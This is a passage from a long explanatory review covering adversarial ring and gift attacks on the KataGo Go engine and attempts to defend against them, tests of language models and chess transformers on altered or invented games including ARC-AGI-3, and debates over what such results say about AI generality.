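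The gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches more, and its win rate drops sharply after 1,024 visits. The damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a longer search finds it, whereas a doomed ring can go uncaptured for much longer. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used one visit, but failed at 256 and 512. The attack requires KataGo to search that part of the board enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows, which is hard for a person to arrange. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the attacker won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

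### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network that the original attacker had beaten.

In each round, the engine first trained against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and 82% against itself. The attacker then trained against the repaired engine until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or ran out of its computing budget. The engine soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. It also kept what it had learned, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round.

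The ninth attacker, which the final engine had not faced before, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every attacker had used a ring, but the stones inside it changed. The inner group was very large in round two and small in rounds four to six. In rounds seven and eight it included kos, and the ninth attacker used a small diamond. Pelrine considers these differences unimportant for a human defender, but they were enough to make the attack work against the engine again.

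To test whether the final engine was safe against an attacker that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds, the researchers trained one from the early version they had used for the gift attack. This attacker also learned to capture rings, but by a different method: it gets the engine to build "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the player can take the other.

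In a sample game in FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training*, the engine forms such joints on moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 they are part of a large ring. At the end, the attacker threatens to cut one of the joints. The engine makes the usual connecting move, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole group. The engine could have saved the group by capturing one of several attacking stones that had only one liberty left.

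This attacker won 81% of games when the engine used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The attackers used 600 visits in these games, but they could also win with less search than the engine. With 64 visits, these two and the gift attacker won between 55% and 91% of their games against engines using 512.

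The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, at least when the engine searched for longer. It is hard to say how much, because training an attacker is unpredictable. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor) before it suddenly found a method that worked against long searches. The bamboo-joint attacker had stopped improving when the researchers ended its training, but more training might have led to a similar breakthrough. The ninth attacker's results show that the engine still has weaknesses at high visit counts.

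The protection also made the engine somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final engine was about 107 Elo weaker than the network it started from, though still well above human level.

### Replacing the convolutional network

All the engines known to lose to cyclic attacks probably used convolutional networks. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* calls this one key property they share, and it could explain their common weakness. These networks have to pass information about a large ring around it step by step. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them.

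Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play, using no games from convolutional networks. At 65,536 visits per move, a version of it reached ninth place on the KGS server, and it won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted from the original one beat it in 78% of games at the same number of visits. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. It had also occasionally beaten ELF OpenGo.

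As a control, the researchers trained a convolutional network with similar settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the attacker trained against the transformer, so that attack doesn't depend on the transformer's design. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger, so undertraining alone doesn't explain the weakness.

Sixteen layers may be too few to evaluate a ring correctly on a full board. If so, the transformer should do much better on small boards, but its attacker still won games at 13 × 13. The researchers also built an 11 × 11 position that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly. A slightly deeper transformer would probably have the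 same problem, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid it.

Combining convolutional layers with transformer layers may help. *ResTNet* (2024) takes this approach, arguing that circular groups require an understanding of the whole board. Tseng and colleagues report that the network handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some of them.

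### The cost of attack and defence

The table compares the attacks. The fourth column gives all the computing used to train each attacker, including the earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the computing used to train the engine it attacked. The last column includes only the additional training.

| Repaired engine | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by engine's visits | Total computing, relative to engine | Additional GPU-days |
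|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted ring | 47% at 4,096 | 13% | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% | About 1,700 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed interior | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% | 293 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% | 5,114 over nine rounds |
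| Nine rounds of training | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% | 1,237 |
| Nine rounds of training | Passes, then ring | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% | 211 |
| Transformer | Adapted ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% | 409 |

The percentages for KataGo understate the computing used by the attacks relative to the defence, because most of KataGo's computing went into learning ordinary Go. The May 2024 network had used about 18,400 GPU-days since the repair began. If only a few tenths of a per cent of that went on games from special positions, the repair itself took less than 100 GPU-days, compared with 293 for the attack that defeated it. By contrast, the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, so even the additional training for its attacker took 73% as much computing as training the engine.

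Repairing a known weakness takes much less computing than finding the next one. In the nine-round experiment, the defence took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on the Alignment Forum, notes that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking an unrepaired KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect an engine completely, if researchers could find attacks with less computing.

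People can also carry out some of these attacks after studying the attackers' games. Pelrine used a large ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits to win with the nearly fixed interior, so the repair had made that attack harder for a person to use. He found the transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

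### Why the weakness persists

The transformer experiment rules out convolution as a necessary cause. It also weakens Wu's earlier suggestion that small filters count a ring's liberties more than once, because a transformer doesn't have to pass information from stone to stone. A transformer could still learn a method that makes a similar mistake, however. The results for *ResTNet* suggest that architecture may affect how bad the weakness is.

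Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. An engine that always plays a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same strength and misconceptions, so it may never explore the positions that would expose those misconceptions. In an example unrelated to rings, their transformer lost one of its professional games after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until its developers added positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer had trained without those positions.

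The researchers didn't train a comparably strong engine without self-play, so they can't tell whether the vulnerability comes from self-play or from deep learning in general. They suggest trying methods that train an engine against a population of strategies, or methods like the one used to train DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. Their nine-round engine trained against opponents other than itself and remained vulnerable, but those opponents had limited variety, since they all descended from one attacker and all built rings.

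Wu puts more emphasis on how rare rings are and how many forms they take. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he gives the example of a rule of thumb for judging eyes, the holes that help keep a group alive. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning that it won't protect the group. But in a ring, two apparently false eyes can keep the whole group alive. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand after a few examples. A network that has rarely encountered such groups applies the usual pattern to them and gets the wrong answer.

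Adding examples doesn't fully solve this, because the outcome also depends on many other details. The groups around and inside the ring may have different numbers of liberties, some shared and some not. They may have eyes of different sizes or be involved in a ko, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Wu describes the number of combinations as an explosion. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, training with the brick on two or three squares was enough for good play on most of the others, but only the brick's location changed there, whereas all these details can change together in Go.

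The attacks fit this account. New attackers repeatedly succeeded by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. The ninth attacker also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The two engines had been repaired with different examples but evidently still shared some gaps.

Wu's account and the self-play explanation are compatible, since self-play is why rings are rare in training. However, they have different implications for repairing the engines. A training method that discovers rings by itself might solve the problem if the main cause is too little variety. But if networks need examples of nearly every combination, even a much more varied method would leave gaps for an attacker to find.

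### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo's developers were still training networks in 2025 to fix blind spots and misjudged positions, according to the project's *Extra Networks* page. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. However, he regards the underlying problem as unsolved and says that nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable in such positions.

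In KataGo's update log, the developers announced the first official release to support transformers on 29 July 2026 and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run began switching to them in late August. On 15 September, the developers reported that training was going well, but that technical problems were probably keeping the transformers from reaching their full strength.

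No one seems to have published a test of a cyclic attack on these transformers, or a newer attack or defence that settles how vulnerable KataGo is now. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo introduced that month, because doing so would have required changes to their software.

The switch to transformers is unlikely to have removed the weakness by itself, since the researchers' own transformer was vulnerable. But that network had no special training on rings and used only a small fraction of KataGo's computing power, so its 78% loss rate isn't a good estimate for the new networks. Testing the new networks against the old attackers wouldn't be enough, because repaired networks have beaten old attackers before and then lost to new ones. A proper test would have to train an attacker specifically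 against the current network.

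## Language models on altered and invented games

KataGo's newest networks are transformers, like most language models, but they still learn by self-play and rely on search. Other researchers have trained transformers to play chess much as a language model learns to write. The network reads a position as a line of text and predicts the next move. It doesn't search, and no simulator removes illegal moves, so it has to learn both the rules and the strategy from examples.

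Users can describe any new rule to general-purpose language models such as GPT and Gemini in ordinary words, whereas KataGo accepts only the rule changes that its developers built in. To play an altered game well, a language model has to interpret the new rule correctly, follow it on every move and find a strategy that suits it, and it may do one of these without the others.

### A transformer trained on ordinary chess

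In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. They excluded from training, and reserved for testing, positions that normal play can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They also tested the model on shuffled starting positions and on some boards with up to 15 white knights.

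The model made only legal moves in ordinary test positions. Its moves were legal 97.2% of the time on boards with extra pieces, 96.5% in Chess960 starting positions and 90.2% on the boards full of knights. In 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, it made four illegal moves. Each time, it moved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its own king from check. The puzzles included 342 positions with a pinned piece, so the model had mostly learned this rule too.

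The quality of its moves fell much more. It chose Stockfish's top move in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, but in about 30% of those with extra pieces, 22.7% of Chess960 starting positions and 2% of the boards full of knights. Several moves can be equally good at the start of a game, so the researchers also checked whether the model's choice was among Stockfish's top ten. It was in 88.8% of Chess960 starting positions, but this is weak evidence that the model chose well. A player has at most 20 legal first moves from such a position, and neither Stockfish nor the model ever advanced a pawn by a single square, which leaves 12. A random choice from those 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

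Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play full games of ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. The model played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. For Horde, the opponents were instead five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program for chess variants. The model also played people and other programs on the website Lichess.

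| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in full games | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among the six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Elo relative to the group average | +88 | −110 | −350 |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

Against the same five opponents, the model was about 240 Elo weaker in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. The full loss may be larger, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 tournament game, and by then the position looks more like ordinary chess. On Lichess, however, the model did almost as well in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also depend on memorised patterns and openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position. Leela, which learned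 from ordinary chess but uses search, was competitive with the best engines in Chess960.

In Horde, the model won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Its input didn't indicate that the goal had changed, but as Black it had a normal army and had already learned from ordinary chess to favor capturing pieces. This tendency suited the new goal, unlike the Hex network's tendencies in Misère Hex. Black's slight advantage in Horde is too small to explain the difference.

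If errors occur independently, a player whose moves are legal 96% of the time will make at least one illegal move in about four out of five games of 40 moves. In ordinary chess, where the rate is 99.92%, this happens in about one game in 30. The model also couldn't take into account the ordinary rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, because it saw only the current position. Opponents on Lichess could therefore easily get a draw by repeating moves.

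### A puzzle specialist with 25 million parameters

Developers of chess-trained language models often use puzzle scores as evidence that a model understands chess. Tang (2026) tested this reasoning in *Generalization or Memorization?* with KinGPT, a model of only 25 million parameters that can't explain a move or hold a conversation. Its best version learned from 13.4 million positions, each paired with the best move, nearly all from the Lichess puzzle collection.

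KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of the 600 positions to solve in a set of 300 checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model more than 100 times as large and trained on chess games, commentary and websites, found one in 27.9%. KinGPT also scored 70.3% across 20 types of puzzle, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about positions in words. This comparison is less exact because the two models attempted different random samples of puzzles.

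Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains these models' benchmark scores, and that puzzles alone are a poor measure of understanding. The conclusion about puzzles is well supported, since a model that has practised enough similar puzzles can outscore one with much broader abilities. The evidence that pattern-matching explains the scores is weaker. Tang removed the exact test positions from KinGPT's training data, so KinGPT had to generalise at least to new puzzles from the same collection. Changing a rule or using a different kind of position would show how far that generalisation goes, but Tang's tests did neither.

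Another version of KinGPT was trained only on positions from Stockfish's games. It found the right move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions and a legal move in only 28.3%. Tang takes this as evidence that the type of training position matters a great deal, but this version had about 240 times fewer training positions. Mészáros and colleagues' transformer also learned from game positions and solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish, so a model can evidently learn to solve puzzles from a large enough collection of games.

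A separate program can help a language model make legal moves. Tang gave chess puzzles to RedPajama, the general language model on which ChessGPT was built, and the model produced a legal move in 19.3% of positions. Tang then added a checker that rejected illegal moves, listed the legal ones and let the model try up to ten times. With the checker, RedPajama found a legal move in 95.3% of positions. The same approach could work for a chess variant if a programmer changed the checker's rules to match.

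The checker also used Stockfish to reject legal but weak moves, and RedPajama's rate of correct moves rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. This isn't good evidence that the model used the feedback intelligently. The two example positions that Tang prints have 33 and 50 legal moves. If only one move were correct, ten different random guesses would find it 30% of the time in the first position and 20% of the time in the second.

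### Telling a model the new rule

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran a well-known early test of altered rules in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They told language models that the knights and bishops in chess had swapped starting squares, then asked whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal. GPT-4 was much less accurate than with ordinary openings, although each piece still moved in the usual way. This suggested that the model's skill at the standard task depended partly on familiar openings. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

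General-purpose models have since become much better at ordinary chess. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with a Lichess blitz rating of 2730 for the median grandmaster. The researchers' own small language model reaches 2697, but it reads positions through one of Lc0's networks, which plays at a nearly superhuman level on its own. A general model that plays a chess variant below grandmaster level may therefore be no weaker at the variant than at ordinary chess.

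Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on whole games, including some they invented so that the model couldn't have seen them in training. Gemini received the rules in words and records of five matches, and then chose its own moves. Its opponent was a tree search that used a simulator Gemini had written for the same game. The table gives Gemini's results over 200 matches of each game in which neither player has hidden information.

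| Game | Invented for the study | Gemini forfeited | Gemini lost in play | Drawn | Gemini won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 0 | 5 | 195 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | 0 | 182 | 1 | 17 |
| Connect Four | No | 3 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Backgammon | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 189 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Generalised chess is the clearest example of a model that can simulate a game's rules accurately but fails to follow them when playing. Gemini's simulators of this game reproduced all 10,000 moves in a separate test set. Yet when Gemini chose moves itself, it forfeited 189 of 200 games by failing to provide a valid move. In generalised tic-tac-toe it never forfeited but still lost 91% of its games because of poor strategy.

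Gemini also forfeited every game of backgammon, so its forfeits in generalised chess don't show that the unfamiliar game confused it. Players didn't receive a list of legal moves, and a single invalid move ended the game. Under these rules, a player whose moves are valid 91% of the time would forfeit about 94% of games in which it has to make 30 moves.

Two differences may explain why Gemini wrote the rules as code more reliably than it followed them. The researchers tested the code against recorded games and reported any errors to the model, which could then correct them. Once the code is right, a computer applies it the same way every time. A model that plays directly has to work out the position and apply the rules again on every move, and in this test it got no feedback on a mistake until it had lost.

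### Invented games with a list of legal moves

The benchmark gg-bench removes most of the difficulty of obeying the rules. To build it, Verma, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, 2025) had OpenAI's o1 model invent 1,000 two-player games and write a program for each. They discarded games that crashed, went on too long or had other faults, which left 126. They then used self-play to train an opponent for each game. On every turn, the language model under test received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and it could try again if its answer wasn't on the list.

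In May 2025, models that answer without extended reasoning won between 7% and 10% of their games, with GPT-4o at 8.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 9.5%. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. More recent models would probably score higher.

The researchers found that GPT-4o's losses usually came from being outplayed, and only occasionally from giving invalid moves. In one of o1's games, Cross Over, players move pieces along a line to capture enemy pieces or reach the other side. The model traded pieces at the front, left its own end undefended, and never moved one of its pieces.

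The opponents weren't especially strong. To make sure each game was winnable, Verma and colleagues saved copies of the opponent at several points in training, chose a pair in which one clearly beat the other, and had the language models play the weaker one. The stronger copies won 91% of their games against these opponents on average, so a score of 36% leaves a lot of room for improvement. But there is no human score for comparison, and the stronger copies had practiced each game for up to a million steps, while the language models had only the written rules.

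Some of the games reward a player who can work out a strategy from the rules alone. In Isolation, for example, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13 and may not claim a square next to a taken one. The player who makes the last legal move wins. The first player can take the middle square and then mirror each of the opponent's moves on the other side of the line. The mirrored move is always legal, so the first player makes the last move. Isolation is an impartial game, like Nim, and self-play can struggle with games of this type. But a first player who notices the symmetry can play perfectly without any practice.

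### Writing a simulator and searching it

Lehrach and colleagues' search program shows how a language model can help to play a new game without choosing the moves. The method has four steps:

1. The language model receives the rules and five recorded games between players who move at random.
2. It writes a simulator of the game in Python, which the researchers call a code world model.
3. Automatic tests compare the simulator with every move in the recorded games. The model corrects any errors until all the tests pass or it has used up its budget.
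4. A Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished simulator to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

With this method, nobody has to program the new rules by hand, and the search needs no trained network. It usually evaluates a new position by playing ten random games from it, so its evaluations aren't biased by training on an older version of the game. But without a network to guide the search, 1,000 simulations explore only a small part of a game as complicated as chess. The program won every game of generalised chess against Gemini, but mostly by forfeit.

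Comparing the simulator with the game's official code is a fairer test. Two players used the same search, one with Gemini's simulator and the other with the official code. The player with Gemini's simulator won 67 games of generalised chess, lost 60 and drew 73. Producing the simulator took an average of just over five calls to the language model.

Lehrach and colleagues also trained new networks inside the simulators with PPO, the training method used in many of the Atari experiments. In games without hidden information, these networks were usually weaker than tree search using the same simulator. Even so, a language model could turn a written description of a new game into a simulator where an engine learns the game from scratch.

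Games with hidden information are harder to simulate because the program must also estimate what a player can't see. For gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, the simulator still got about a quarter of its test moves wrong after 500 calls to the model. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to train smaller models to write simulators, also found games with hidden information much harder.

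Even a simulator that passes every test can be wrong in an important way. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a small army game with a tiebreak: if the game reaches its move limit, the player with more material wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between players that search. A simulator that lacks the rule can easily pass tests based on random games. The chance that the rule never comes up in N such games is

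(1 − 0.025)ᴺ

With five games, the number that Lehrach and colleagues used, this is 88%. With 100 games, it is 8%.

The missing rule made the search play worse. In 4,800 games, a search that used the incomplete simulator scored 40.4% against the same search with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had the correct rules. The error was easy to miss because the incomplete simulator was right about at least 98% of the positions that its search visited. KataGo's mistake about rings went unnoticed for a similar reason.

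Lehrach and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the model the full rules as well as the recorded games. Aguilar Martín's results suggest that the written rules matter most. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family correctly coded the rules they were given, but they didn't work out the missing tiebreak from examples, even when the examples were chosen to show it. Stating a rule change explicitly is therefore much safer than relying on the model to infer it from examples. Testing the simulator on games between competent players also helps. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game by a strong player exposed an error that the random games had missed.

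### Games with no instructions

A newer benchmark requires models to work out all the rules themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes original puzzle games played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but receives no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine several rules.

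The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. People can solve all of the games, though not every participant necessarily finished every one. In March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%.

Scores rose very quickly over the rest of the year:

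| Date | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading AI models | Official | Below 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The first three results come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which published the two for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

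GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official leaderboard runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

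*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to this software. Both tests used the same model, so the software does account for the 37-point difference. But according to ARC Prize's description, it gives the model a better memory and no information about the games. People also remember their earlier reasoning while they play, so the higher score is the more natural one to compare with theirs. The Standard score better shows how well a model copes when it has to decide what to write down.

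The effect of extra reasoning supports this interpretation. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the adapter it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

Programs can also do well on much smaller budgets. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the research group Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%. The winning programs are open source and can run without an internet connection, so they don't depend on a commercial model such as Astra.

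Training on similar puzzles may account for some of the improvement. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, for which developers could generate and solve millions of practice puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' numerical code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore made its games differ from one another and from existing video games.

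The originality of the ARC-AGI-3 games also limits how much their scores show about altered versions of familiar games. A model playing chess with a changed rule has to override what it learned about the usual rule, but few learned habits interfere with playing an ARC-AGI-3 game. Unlike gg-bench, ARC-AGI-3 also has no trained opponent that looks for weaknesses.

According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the position and plan its moves. This resembles the simulators that Gemini wrote from instructions, except that GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules by playing. The GPT-5.4 models had failed to infer even one missing rule from recorded games. GPT-6 Astra is newer, but it could also test its guesses by choosing what to try next, which a model that only reads recorded games can't do.

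## What the results imply for claims of generality

"General" can describe a method that people can retrain for many tasks, or a single trained model that handles many tasks without retraining. DeepMind claimed the first kind for AlphaZero. Companies that build large language models usually claim the second, which requires different evidence.

### What DeepMind claimed for AlphaZero

DeepMind published its full study of AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except that they adjusted the random noise that makes self-play explore and the size of the training updates. David Silver told reporters that the goal was a "general-purpose learning system", according to VentureBeat (2018).

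Making the method more general meant giving up an advantage in Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for Go alone, used this to get eight training positions from every one it played. Chess has no such symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did without it. AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, fewer than the 3.1 million AlphaGo Zero eventually completed.

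Later work supports this claim about the method. The method has worked for nine chess variants at DeepMind and for dozens of more unusual games on consumer hardware. The one clear exception is Nim, where a small AlphaZero-style engine learned almost nothing with seven heaps. This result casts some doubt on DeepMind's suggestion that the method could master "potentially any perfect information game" (any game in which nothing is hidden).

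In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the study, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) noted that AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks". They called AlphaZero an important step towards overcoming this problem because one algorithm had mastered three games. But being able to train a new network for a modified game doesn't make the existing network any better at it. The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe engine, which used AlphaZero's method, went from winning every game to losing every game when the brick moved one square.

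### What laboratories claim now

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No experiment could confirm or refute a claim in this form.

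OpenAI's more specific claims are easier to test. Fried's examples include formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. These are claims about a general model, since one model does all these tasks, but Fried adds that it is not yet clear how well Astra can do such work without critical errors.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser (2026) interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, makes a clearer argument. He treats generality and level of skill as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. He thinks language is what makes these models general, because predicting the next word of a text requires knowledge of the world, and people can then ask the model to do almost anything.

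Altered games support this view only in part. A user can tell a language model that connecting two sides of a Hex board now loses, while the Hex network had no input for such a message. But a model that accepts any request may still carry it out badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted every game researchers described to it and lost nearly all of them, except for draws at tic-tac-toe.

### Marcus's predictions

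DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that its designers had built a great deal into it and its successor. He described thinking, in people or machines, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing information, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and its only algorithm would be something like a rule for adjusting weights. AlphaZero began with tree search, convolutional layers, a board of fixed dimensions and the rules of the game.

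Marcus therefore thought that AlphaZero's success showed the value of building in the right structure. He expected the same machinery to work for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, but "with diminishing effectiveness the further one moves from its core cases". He also made more specific predictions, which later experiments have tested.

Marcus wrote that the system might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size or shape. This was true of AlphaZero's design, but KataGo later learned to play on every size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 with one set of weights. Marcus made the same prediction for a reversed goal, such as trying to lose. The Hex network lost every game of Misère Hex at first, but further training fixed this, and starting from the old weights gave it an advantage over a network trained from scratch.

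Marcus also pointed out that AlphaZero couldn't learn the rules of a new game and relied on programmers to supply them. A language model can now read the rules and write a simulator for the game. This only partly counts against him, because he favoured systems that combine neural networks with older techniques such as tree search. A language model that writes a simulator for a search program is such a system.

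Some of the Atari results also support Marcus's view that built-in structure helps. When researchers gave agents positions relative to the player, the average loss from changes to the games fell from 30% to 4%. But he considered this argument the weaker part of his case, because nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

### Chollet on skill and the cost of acquiring it

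In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or more training data. He gives the example of a program that stores situations with good actions for each and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well, yet it would be no better at handling situations unlike its examples.

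Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. At ten minutes a game, a person playing nonstop would need more than 800 years to play that many.

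He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks, and extreme generalisation covers entirely new kinds of task. He adds that the strictest test uses situations that the developers didn't anticipate either. By this standard, KataGo's play under many rule sets is mostly local generalisation, because its developers chose the rules and trained the network on them.

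One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which he calls very brittle because players who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. But OpenAI reported that the agent won over 99% of its public games. Both can be accurate if a few teams found a tactic that worked repeatedly while everyone else kept losing, because the win rate is an average over all those games.

Other researchers doubt that intelligence is only efficiency in learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of a much broader concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's definition may be so narrow that its tests measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

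ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the benchmark that Chollet proposed in 2019, tests his idea fairly directly, because it rewards a model for working out unfamiliar games in few actions. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on almost every level. Chollet had allowed at the time that methods based on deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, provided that researchers measured this ability directly. The result is strong evidence that these methods now generalise more strongly.

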